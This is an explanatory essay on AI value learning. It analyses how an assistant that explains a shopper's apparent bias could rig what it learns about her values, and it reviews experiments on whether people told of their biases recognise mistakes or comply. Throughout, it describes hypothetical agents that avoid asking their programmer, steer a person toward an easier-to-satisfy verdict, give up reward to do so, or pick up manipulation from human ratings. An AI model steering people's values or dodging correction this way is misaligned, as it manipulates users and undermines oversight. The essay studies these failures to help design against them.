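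### What a verdict is worth to the learner

Suppose the assistant can score 10 points if her verdict is "bias" and only 4 if it is "preference". "Bias" means manners don't count, so the assistant only has to find the lowest price, which it does well. "Preference" means they do count, so it must also predict how each vendor will treat her, which it does badly. The assistant can choose between two true explanations. She will say "bias" with probability 0.8 after explanation A, which is about her irritation, and with probability 0.3 after explanation B, which is about her dislike of rewarding rude people.

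- Value of A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8
- Value of B: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

The gap of 3 points is (0.8 − 0.3) × (10 − 4), the effect of the explanation on the verdict multiplied by the effect of the verdict on the score. If either effect were zero, the assistant would have nothing to gain. The calculation does not include what the buyer actually values. If the assistant could score higher under the verdict "preference", it would choose B.

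The assistant would also accept a loss of up to 3 points to use A. If A required a long, tedious conversation that lowered the score by 2 points under either verdict, A would still be worth 6.8, more than B.

The assistant's calculation favours A even if A is wrong more often than the other explanation. Suppose each buyer's discount either is or isn't a bias, and that it is one for a share *b* of buyers like her. A perfectly accurate test would return "bias" at the rate *b* with either explanation. Since 0.8 and 0.3 cannot both equal *b*, at least one explanation must produce errors. Whatever *b* is, one of them must be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

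If no fact settles what the buyer values, neither verdict is an error. The assistant is then deciding what she will value, and it chooses one answer because that answer is easier to serve.

### Avoiding the question

A learner can also affect what it learns by not asking. In Armstrong's "cake or death" example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, whose answer will settle which view is right.

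A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks what to value, it will end up making either one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will have by then. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, according to *Cake, or death!*, a forum post on the same problem. This is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

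This improved agent still fails if it can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the programmer will say "cake". Asking would then earn it 1 point. If it doesn't ask, its values remain evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5 points, so it stays silent. *Cake, or death!* attributes this to a badly designed learning rule, under which the agent's values change when it hears an answer but not when it predicts one. If cakes were the easier option, the same agent would give up some of its score to get the answer.

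The shopping assistant might skip the explanation test for the same reason. Suppose it can tell from the buyer's record that she will say "preference" after any explanation, and that running the test would earn it 4 points. Without the test, it still gives each verdict a probability of 0.5. If buying on price alone earns it 10 points when the discount is a bias and none when it is a preference, it expects an average of 5. By its own estimate, it does better to skip the test and ignore her wishes.

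Armstrong's first remedy was a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give any value later must equal the probability it gives that value now, as with a rational person's beliefs.

Armstrong then found a case that obeys the rule and still goes wrong. The agent can now make three of the easier option or one of the harder, and it will learn whether cake or death is easier before it acts. If it asks for guidance, a reliable source will tell it that the harder option is the right one. Cake and death are equally likely to be harder, so asking leaves the probability of each value at 50%. But the agent avoids asking, because having to make the harder option would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule to require that, given any fact, such as which option is easier, the expected probability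 of each value is the same whatever the agent does.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong and colleagues later generalized these problems. A history *h* is the complete record of what an agent does and observes. A reward function *R* here scores a whole history. A learning process ρ takes a history and returns a probability for each reward function, P(*R* | *h*, ρ). In the explanation test, the history includes the explanation and the buyer's reply, and there are two candidate reward functions, one for each verdict.

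The agent starts with a prior ξ about which environment it is in, and chooses a policy π to maximise

V(π) = Σₕ P(*h* | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(*R* | *h*, ρ) × *R*(*h*)

The agent can raise this total in two ways. It can increase *R*(*h*) by acting so that the history scores well under a given reward function, as its designers intended. Or it can shift P(*R* | *h*, ρ) by acting so that it learns a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

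A process is **unriggable** if, at every point in the history, the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whichever policy it follows from then on. Otherwise the process is **riggable**, and an agent rigs it by using its actions to push this average in a chosen direction. The vendor example is riggable because the average is 80% "bias" after explanation A and 30% after B.

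A process is **uninfluenceable** if its result depends on facts that the agent can discover but cannot change. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) × P(μ | *h*, ξ)

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the reply as final. A learner that can give a buyer one of two explanations and accepts her answer is in the same position.

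| What the learner believes about buyers | "Bias" after A | "Bias" after B | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half say "bias" after either explanation, half say "preference" after either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each explanation has an even chance of "bias", independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| All say "bias" after A and "preference" after B | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

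Either explanation reveals a view that buyers in the first group already had, but the learner determines the last group's verdict by choosing which explanation to give.

In the middle row, neither explanation raises the average, but a quarter of the buyers would say "bias" after A and "preference" after B. For the process to be uninfluenceable, some fact about such a buyer would have to determine her verdict. But the learner becomes certain of "bias" when it hears her answer after A and certain of "preference" when it hears her answer after B, so that fact would have to make her verdict both, which is impossible. An explanation test that treats the answer as final therefore cannot be uninfluenceable for people whose answers depend on the explanation, including people with underdetermined values.

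Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's current belief about a fixed fact must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. The converse is almost true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and so leads to the same best behaviour.

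The matching process may involve strange goals, however. In the middle row, a buyer who says "bias" after both explanations would need the reward function 1.5 × "bias" − 0.5 × "preference", and one whose answers conflict would need 0.5 × "bias" + 0.5 × "preference". If the buyer says "bias" after A, the learner can't tell which kind of buyer it has, and the average of the two reward functions is exactly "bias". The equivalence is therefore about averages and doesn't show that anybody holds these values.

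An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it tries to make its own side lose. The chance that the goal will be a white victory is 50% whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

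*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes such cases as unstable because they generally become riggable if the agent can get extra information. If the chess agent could see the coin before deciding, for example, it could pick its goal. A shopping assistant with a long record of the buyer's behaviour may have the same advantage. Once it can predict her reply to each explanation, a buyer in the middle row whose answers conflict moves to the last row. So getting better at predicting people can make a learning process riggable even if its rules stay the same.

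More freedom in what to say has a similar effect. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, whose title refers to gaining reward by tampering with the reward signal, describes a bot that guards a private section of a forum. Its designers reward it for admitting users who know the password. The process is unriggable if the bot can send only one message, asking for the password, but if it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then let them in. A learner gains the same kind of freedom when it goes from giving one fixed explanation to writing its own. The fixed explanation may have been slanted, but the learner couldn't change it for its own gain.

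Even a value learner that reasons correctly can gain by influencing what people say they want. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* answers the objection that a proper value learner has nothing to rig, because it assumes there is a true reward function, starts with a prior over the possibilities and updates on evidence. In the paper's example, an AI knows an operation would help a patient but may not operate without consent. It would try to persuade the patient, because it needs permission and already knows the operation is a good idea. A person's verdict on their own bias can also serve as permission. If an assistant may ignore a vendor's manners only after the buyer has disowned the discount she applies for them, it has a reason to get her to disown it, however sound its beliefs about her are.

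Uninfluenceable learning also has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid that, designers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They can make any process uninfluenceable by defining the right answer as the one a person would have given if the agent had never acted, but the agent then has to work out what that answer would have been.

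### Paying to steer

An agent that can rig its learning may choose an action that is worse by every standard it might end up with. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career it ends up with. The child asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by both standards, with 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

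The tedious conversation about the buyer's irritation is the same kind of action. For simplicity, suppose the assistant's score depends only on the standard and on whether it used explanation A. Using A lowers the score by 2 points.

| Standard | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| "Bias" | 8 | 10 |
| "Preference" | 2 | 4 |
| Average, given how she will answer | 6.8 | 5.8 |

B is better by either standard, but A has the higher average because it makes the generous standard more likely. The buyer has a conversation that doesn't help her, whatever she values.

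Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never does it. An agent with a riggable process doesn't always do it either. If both verdicts were worth 7 points, for example, the assistant would have no reason to give up points to secure one of them. But for every riggable process, some set of reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward, even if the way it learns stayed the same. A designer who leaves a process riggable is therefore relying on the actual reward functions not having this effect.

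Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small simulation. An agent on a 4 × 3 grid could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father stood nearer than the mother. Until the agent asked a parent, its reward weighted the two careers equally. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and, for comparison, trained a second agent whose goal was always the career she would have named. Both agents learned by trial and error.

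| What the agent knew about the answers | What the first agent learned to do | Its score by its own count | Its score by the mother's answer | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Ask the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
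| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent walked to the mother to get an answer it could already predict with certainty, because its reward would change only once it heard the answer. In the second, it avoided both parents, and its own estimate of its reward was high while it lost points by the correct standard. In the third, it had no way to shift the average, so it asked the nearer parent, who gave the wrong answer half the time. The researchers built the simulation to illustrate the theorems, so it doesn't show how often a real system would behave like this.

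Adjusting the agent's goals can cancel this incentive, and Armstrong and colleagues give a general recipe for doing so. In the vendor example, if explanation B is the default, the recipe changes the assistant's goal whenever it uses A, subtracting half of the "bias" reward function from whatever it learns and adding half of the "preference" one. Leaving aside the cost of the conversation, a "bias" verdict after A is then worth 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, and a "preference" verdict is worth 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. The average is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, the same as for B, so the assistant no longer gains by choosing A. But if it does use A and the buyer says "preference", its goal becomes 1.5 × "preference" − 0.5 × "bias", which penalises it for doing well by a standard she has just rejected. The recipe also treats B as correct without argument.

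### Steering by habit

A system can steer people without gaining anything from it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, and an intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. An incentive isn't enough to produce manipulation, because a system may never learn to exploit it. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

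Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a language model might learn to manipulate people. It might imitate manipulation in the human text it was trained on, such as novels, or it might learn manipulation from human ratings, since training rewards approval however the model gets it. One possible example of the second is the authoritative tone that models often take even when they are wrong, which may have persuaded raters to approve wrong answers.

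Explanations of behaviour could acquire a slant from both imitation and ratings. Popular writing about psychology is full of named biases, so a model that imitates it may cite one whenever a price looks odd. Ratings might favour the opposite slant, because people probably prefer hearing that they have high standards to hearing that they were in a bad mood. Both directions are guesses, but if raters preferred one kind of explanation in even 55% of comparisons, a model trained to give the answer most likely to win approval could end up giving that kind nearly every time.

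In the vendor example, an explainer that used A and B equally often would get "bias" verdicts 55% of the time. One that habitually used A 90% of the time would get them 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of the time, even if the verdict didn't affect its score.

The definitions of rigging and influence still apply to how such a system learns, because the average verdict depends on its actions, whether they come from calculation or habit. The results about sacrificing reward don't carry over, because they assume an agent that maximises its score. A system that steers by habit won't sacrifice reward to do so, and it may steer towards the verdict that is harder to satisfy.

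Making both verdicts equally rewarding would remove a maximiser's incentive to slant its explanations, but it wouldn't change a habit of slanting them. A habit should be easier to find, though, because it will probably show up when researchers present the same case many times, while a maximiser might slant its explanations only when that increases its reward. A habit can still do a lot of damage if one model explains behaviour to millions of people and shifts all their values in the same direction.

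### Are today's language models value learners of this kind?

There is a good case that chatbots trained on human feedback don't gain by choosing one explanation over another. In the standard method, developers collect ratings, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to score well on it. When someone later asks a chatbot why they paid less for chocolates, the answer they settle on doesn't become the standard for scoring the chatbot. The values it was trained on came from the raters, and it gains nothing from what this user decides. Evidence of a motive was also thin in 2023, when Carroll and colleagues called work on measuring the incentives and intents of language models preliminary.

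The objection is right about a chatbot that only answers a question, but it is weaker for an assistant that explains, asks and then acts. Suppose a developer trains a shopping assistant using the customer's rating at the end of each task as the reward, and the ratings follow the scores in the vendor example. Tasks in which the assistant happened to give explanation A would receive an average reward of 8.8, and tasks with B would receive 5.8. Training strengthens whatever tends to come before a high reward, so the assistant would gradually give A more often. It would not need to calculate what a verdict is worth, and the developer might not think of it as a value learner.

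Honest ratings would limit how much the assistant gains by choosing an explanation. If the buyer minds dealing with rude vendors, she may rate the purchases badly, and the assistant would learn that A leads to bad ratings. But if she has accepted that she valued rude vendors' goods less only because she was irritated, she may judge the purchases on price. If her value was underdetermined, she has no earlier view that could make her object.

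Training on whole tasks also gives a system longer to benefit from its influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system cannot get someone addicted with a single suggestion but might with many. They add that a company can create similar pressure without training for long-term results, if it repeatedly retrains and adjusts a system and keeps whatever earns the most. A company that compared versions of a shopping assistant by customer ratings could likewise select one that favours A, even if each version had been trained only on single replies.

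Whether a system has the incentive therefore depends on how its developers train and select it, so knowing that it is a language model isn't enough to tell. Carroll and colleagues describe a common way to check, which is to draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. For the shopping assistant, the explanation affects the verdict, the verdict affects the purchases, and the purchases affect the rating. For the chatbot that answers one question, the path stops at the verdict unless the user rates the explanation itself. In that case, the chatbot has a reason to give explanations that people like, whichever verdict they lead to.

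## What happens when people are told about their own biases?

The 80% and 30% rates at which buyers disowned the discount after the shopping assistant's two explanations were assumptions. The closest real data come from studies in which economists and psychologists find a choice that looks like a mistake, point it out to the person who made it, and let them choose again. These studies are almost the same as the explanation test, except that most of the choices are between gambles.

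People who change their choice after hearing an explanation of their bias may have recognised a mistake, which is what the explanation test is meant to detect. But they may instead have yielded to a researcher who seemed to know better, in which case the verdict reflects the researcher's opinion. Psychologists use the term "demand effect" for the pressure to give researchers what they seem to want. An AI that explains people's behaviour to them could exert the same pressure.

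### One pair of choices, two explanations

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put gambling problems to the American statistician Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris. Savage's answers broke the sure-thing principle, a rule in his own theory of rational choice. He thought it over, changed his answers and concluded he had corrected an error. Allais thought answers like Savage's first ones were reasonable.

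According to the sure-thing principle, a person choosing between two options should ignore any circumstances in which both give the same result. As an illustration, suppose someone faces two problems. In each, they choose between a safe lottery and a risky one, then draw one of 100 numbered tickets to determine their prize.

| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe | €10 | €10 | €10 |
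| Problem 1, risky | €0 | €14 | €10 |
| Problem 2, safe | €10 | €10 | €0 |
| Problem 2, risky | €0 | €14 | €0 |

Allais had in mind people who choose the safe lottery in problem 1 and the risky one in problem 2. Savage would say that the last column distracted them. Within each problem, the tickets in that column pay the same whichever lottery they choose, and without it the two problems are identical, so the choices should match. Allais would say that certainty has a value of its own. The safe lottery in problem 1 guarantees €10, which is worth holding on to. In problem 2 the person will probably win nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger prize.

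Both explanations describe the table correctly, but one makes the pair of choices look like a bias and the other makes it look like a preference. Explaining the rude vendor's discount by irritation or by disapproval made the same difference.

In their 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices of this kind, showed them an argument against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern, though the sample was too small for much statistical analysis. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both answers before choosing. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) calls the outcome puzzling, because participants rated the argument for breaking the principle as more compelling, yet most of them then followed the principle in the Allais problem. An AI trying to learn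 these people's values would have reached a different conclusion if it had asked which argument convinced them than if it had observed their later choices.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment online, with 147 volunteers and real money. Each volunteer made 30 choices, then saw the two relevant ones again beside an argument against them. The 60 people who had broken the principle read Savage's argument, and the 87 who had followed it read Allais's. Everyone also read in the instructions that they were under no obligation to behave as the economists suggested, and then made the two choices again.

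| Argument they read | People | Changed their choices to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's, for the principle | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Allais's, for breaking it | 87 | 31 (36%) |

The total number of people breaking the principle hardly changed, from 60 to 61, because the effects of the two arguments cancelled out. But the arguments created a pattern that was absent from the original choices. At first, about as many people had chosen risky then safe as safe then risky, so the sample did not show the pattern that Allais defended. Afterwards, 50 people chose safe then risky, and only 11 chose the reverse.

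The Osnabrück figures also give a rough idea of how much an explainer could achieve by giving everyone the same argument. The estimate assumes that an argument never drives away people who already agree with it. If all 147 people had read Savage's argument, the 87 who already followed the principle and the 32 converts would make 119 followers, or 81%. If all had read Allais's, the 33 who abandoned the principle (31 in the way he recommends and 2 in the reverse way) would leave 54 followers, or 37%. These shares are not far from the shopping assistant's 80% and 30%.

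The Osnabrück researchers thought these people were not just doing as they were told, because obedience should have produced the same rate of switching after either argument, and significantly more people switched after Savage's. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the two arguments went to different people, and those who had broken the principle may have been choosing more carelessly and been readier to change. Some arguments may also be easier to obey than others.

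The people who chose risky then safe provide better evidence, because nobody has a good argument for that combination. After reading Savage's argument, 16 people switched from that combination to following the principle, while only 2 switched the other way. People seem readiest to treat a choice as a mistake when no good argument supports it, which fits the contrast between the buyer who follows random digits and the buyer who marks down a rude vendor.

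In another Osnabrück experiment, some participants read only the argument against their choice, while others read the arguments for both sides. The two groups were about equally likely to switch, so reading a defence of their own choice did not make people noticeably more likely to keep it. This result is hard to reconcile with simple obedience, since people who read both arguments had no single piece of advice to obey.

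In 1999, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West extended the comparison of arguments to a wider range of reasoning problems. They tested Slovic and Tversky's idea that the better people understand a correct principle, the more they will accept it. If so, arguments for the textbook answer should persuade more people than arguments against it. This held for several problems, but the exceptions included some about base rates, the background frequencies that people tend to neglect when they judge a particular case.

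People who understand the competing rules do not always choose as Savage recommends either. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a researcher trained participants to understand three rules: the independence axiom (a close relative of the sure-thing principle), Allais's rule, and the reverse of Allais's rule. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais recommends.

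### Rules that people chose for themselves

In one of the earliest of these experiments, in 1968, K. R. MacCrimmon gave business executives arguments for and against five rules of decision theory, then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the rules either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried about compliance, because he might have unintentionally swayed the executives in conversation. An AI that explains behaviour in an open-ended chat could sway people in the same way.

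Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used neither conversation nor argument. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and some were later paid according to that decision. Participants accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time.

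Participants then chose among lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, participants saw each rule they had broken beside the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything alone. The researchers paid for these revised decisions as they had for the original ones.

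Nielsen and Rehbeck added an opposite for every rule to find out how many people would accept any rule they were shown. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. Participants accepted these absurd rules only about 10% of the time. Those who accepted one and then broke it got the same chance to revise.

| What participants did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
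|---|---|---|
| Left it as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Did both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

The 20% roughly measures how often people follow a rule merely because they are shown it, so that kind of compliance cannot account for most of the 47% for standard rules. The difference also appeared among participants who had accepted both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 40% of conflicts and the opposite one in 19%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due only to unusual confusion among people who accept absurd rules.

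The difference disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people online, through the survey platform Prolific, and tested only the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third one should not reverse a person's preference between them. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that the online sample was less attentive and gave noisier answers. They also point out that in the laboratory, the results for this axiom and its opposite had already been closer than for some other axioms. Still, a value learner would probably be dealing with people more like the online sample, answering on a phone while doing something else.

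Another result from the online study fits poorly with the view that revision shows recognition. If people change their choices because they have thought more carefully, the more reflective participants should do it most. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether participants tended to check an intuitive answer before accepting it. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often, changing their choices in 27% of cases and dropping the rule in 30%.

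This could mean that less reflective people defer more. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people may instead use a rule to settle choices they found difficult. One participant said that the lotteries where they had broken the rule were the hardest to choose between, so they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. Such a person had no firm preference and used the rule to supply one, rather than discovering a mistake or giving in to someone else.

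Refusing to revise is just as hard to interpret. The most popular rule in the laboratory was to prefer a lottery if, for every possible prize, it gives a better chance of winning more than that prize. Participants accepted this rule 90% of the time, yet when their choices broke it, they left the conflict unresolved in 49% of cases. They may have meant those choices, or not seen why they broke the rule.

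Participants may also have been tired. They left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where choosing without a rule cost $1, which produced more conflicts to work through, the share rose from 33% to 65%. A learner that treats "I stand by it" as a sign of a preference would infer more preferences the longer it kept asking.

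### A second look at retirement savings

Benjamin and colleagues tried to show people their inconsistencies without arguing for any particular choice. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make the same hypothetical retirement investment decisions in several formats. For example, one format might show a gamble in two stages, each with a 50% chance, and another might show it in one stage with a 25% chance of each result. When a student's choices differed between formats, the researchers displayed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. The student could then change either choice, swap both or keep them.

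The researchers also asked the same question about pairs of choices that already matched. These pairs served as a control, showing how often people change an answer simply because they are asked about it. The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of the mismatched pairs and 1.9% of the matched ones.

By the end of the second session, the share of possible mismatches that occurred had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. But one kind was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%). In these mismatches, students took a different amount of risk after turning down a safe investment than they did when they had never had that option. The students saw the same sort of screen for these pairs as for the others, so if they had simply been trying to look consistent, these mismatches should have declined too.

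The placebo is less convincing because students who already gave matching answers felt no pressure to change them, whether they were obedient or independent. The 1.9% rules out the idea that people change any answer they are asked about, but they may still change an answer when someone points out a mismatch, because that looks like something they should fix.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked some students why they had revised their choices. The most common answer was that they had made a mistake (45.7%), but 38.4% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Another 9.4% said that they found some options equally good. About 1% said that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on this last figure, because people may not notice or admit to such a motive.

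Benjamin and colleagues count the 38.4% as endorsing the rule, arguing that deliberation had helped these students understand their preferences better. But a student can say that the questions changed what they wanted without saying that their first choice was wrong when they made it. The explanation test doesn't allow for this answer, so it would count the earlier choice as a bias even if the student had meant it at the time.

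If the procedure uncovered preferences that people already had, the final choices from the two sessions should agree much more often than the initial ones. They agreed only slightly more often, 72.2% of the time compared with 68.1% for the initial choices. Some of the disagreement arose because most students faced different amounts of money in the second session. Among those who faced the same amounts, agreement was 72.5% for initial choices and 77.7% for final ones. So even though these students had two rounds in each session to reconsider their choices and remove contradictions, more than a fifth of their final choices were different a few weeks later.

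Part of the improvement in experiments like these may occur even without an explanation. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which participants made 25 risky choices, made them again, and then could revise some of them, without being told about any rule. Their average score still rose from 0.676 to 0.761, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency with the standard theory. An experimenter who had explained a rule before the revisions might have attributed this increase to the explanation.

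### When people correct the wrong half

Theorists largely agree on what consistency would require in choices between gambles, even if they disagree about whether people should want it. There is usually no such agreement for choices about values. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help one particular person than to help a larger number who appear only as statistics. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, participants received $5 for completing a short survey on their use of technology and were then invited to donate to Save the Children.

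Some participants first learned that people tend to give more to an identified victim than to statistical ones. They then gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical ones, so the lesson removed the inconsistency but reduced total donations. Small and colleagues, quoted by the British Psychological Society, concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness".

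The finding is now doubtful. A preregistered replication by Maier and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no evidence that identified victims attracted larger gifts, so there was no difference for a lesson about the bias to reduce. The replication doesn't show that the effect never occurs, but the original experiment isn't reliable evidence that learning about a bias makes people less generous. This is also a problem for anyone who explains behaviour using published psychology, because someone could be told that a photograph had influenced their donation, believe it and give less, even though the photograph had made no difference to them.

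People who learn that two of their responses are inconsistent still have to decide which one to change. Participants who heard that they valued one child more than many could have made their two gifts consistent by raising the smaller one, which would have done more good on any ordinary view of charity. Small and colleagues also measured what people gave but not whether they stood by it, so a person might have given less after the lesson and regretted it.

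The buyer with the €4 discount faces the same choice. So far the shopping assistant has assumed that if she disowns the discount, she values the chocolates at €10, the amount she offers the polite vendor. But she could also remove the gap by offering everyone €6. The assistant should then buy neither box, because the rude vendor charges €8 and the polite one €9.

The explanation affects this decision too. She will probably settle on €10 if the learner tells her that rudeness made the chocolates look worse, and on €6 if it tells her that the polite vendor's charm made them look better. Both explanations could be true, and she could call the gap a bias after hearing either one. The learner therefore can't work out which price to use just from her calling the gap a bias, and has to ask what she would pay once the influence is gone.

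### Having people explain themselves

One way to avoid slanting the explanation is to let the person supply it. Benjamin and colleagues found two papers on a similar approach, in which participants wrote down their reasons before making risky decisions. One problem described the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost, a change in wording that ordinarily makes people choose differently. Miller and Fagley reported in 1991 that writing down reasons eliminated the difference. In 1997, Sieck and Yates found in three experiments that writing down reasons reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

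Neither pair of researchers analysed the reasons people gave, so we don't know whether participants had noticed the influence of the wording or had merely slowed down. Benjamin and colleagues also warn that giving reasons helps with some tasks, such as typical school mathematics problems, but harms performance on tasks that depend on something people can't easily put into words, including decisions based on feelings.

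In the best-known example, a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate several strawberry jams. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters than the other students' ratings did. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who analyse their reasons focus on features that are easy to describe, then adjust their opinion to match what they have said.

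Agreement with experts is a questionable standard here, because a student may sincerely prefer a jam that experts dislike. But if the explanation is right, giving reasons favours values that are easy to put into words. The buyer can easily say that manners shouldn't affect the price of chocolate. She would find it harder to say why a stranger's insult spoils an evening, and she may drop a preference only because she has failed to express it.

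Research on choice blindness gives a more serious reason to distrust people's accounts of themselves. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants usually did not notice the switch. Many gave reasons without hesitation, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

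Later experiments did the same with answers to questions about morals and politics, and many participants defended the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before. When researchers asked again afterwards, participants' views had tended to move towards the answers they had been led to believe were theirs. In one study, this shift was still present a week later.

Unlike the explanation test, these experiments involve deception, but they still matter for the question at the end of the test. If people can stand by an answer they never gave, the fact that they stand by an answer is poor evidence that they held it beforehand. And if defending an answer can lead people to keep holding it, the test may create the preference it records.

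Choice blindness doesn't look like a demand effect either, because participants who overlooked the switch had no reason to think the experimenter wanted anything except an honest explanation. They formed a view on the spot from the materials in front of them and took it for one they already had, rather than recognising a mistake or yielding to an authority.

### Telling recognition from compliance

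A revised answer could therefore mean at least three things, and two measurements would help distinguish them. First, researchers could assign opposing explanations at random, whatever people had originally chosen, and compare the two groups' answers. Second, they could ask again some weeks later without giving any explanation, preferably through someone who doesn't know what each person had heard.

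| What happened to the person | Groups that heard opposing explanations | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a mistake | Give the same mix of answers | Keep the new answer |
| Yielded to the explainer | Each lean towards the explanation they heard | Return to the old answer |
| Formed a view on the spot | Each lean towards the explanation they heard | Keep the new answer |

Random assignment matters because different people may value different things. If some participants really care about certainty and others don't, they should disagree whichever explanation they get. But random assignment should put the same proportion of each in both groups, so a difference between the groups must come from the explanation. A third group should get another chance to answer without an explanation, since Breig and Feldman's participants became more consistent without one.

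None of the gambling experiments described here took both measurements. The Osnabrück researchers used opposing arguments, but they assigned them according to people's first choices and asked again immediately. Benjamin and colleagues waited weeks before asking again, but gave no opposing explanations. Their students had more mismatches at the start of the second session than at the end of the first, but fewer than at the start of the first. One would expect this partial return if some of them had yielded. The reduction that lasted could come from recognition or from a habit of answering consistently that they learned in the first session.

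Paying people according to their revised choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck and the Osnabrück researchers did, discourages them from answering just to please someone, but less than one might hope. Such an answer costs them little when two lotteries are almost equally attractive, and those are the cases in which people are easiest to sway. In the illustration above, the risky lottery is worth only 30 cents more on average than the safe one, so someone who is unsure which they prefer gives up very little by agreeing with an economist.

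Opposing explanations are also informative only if they are about equally good. Nielsen and Rehbeck made their opposite rules deliberately unappealing, so their experiment could identify people who would follow any rule, but not people who would follow any rule that sounded sensible. The rude vendor's discount has a sensible explanation on each side. Both arguments were also sensible in Osnabrück, and the evidence from there suggests that perhaps a third to a half of people would change their answer about the discount after hearing the case against that answer. No experiment described here shows that they would be correcting a mistake.

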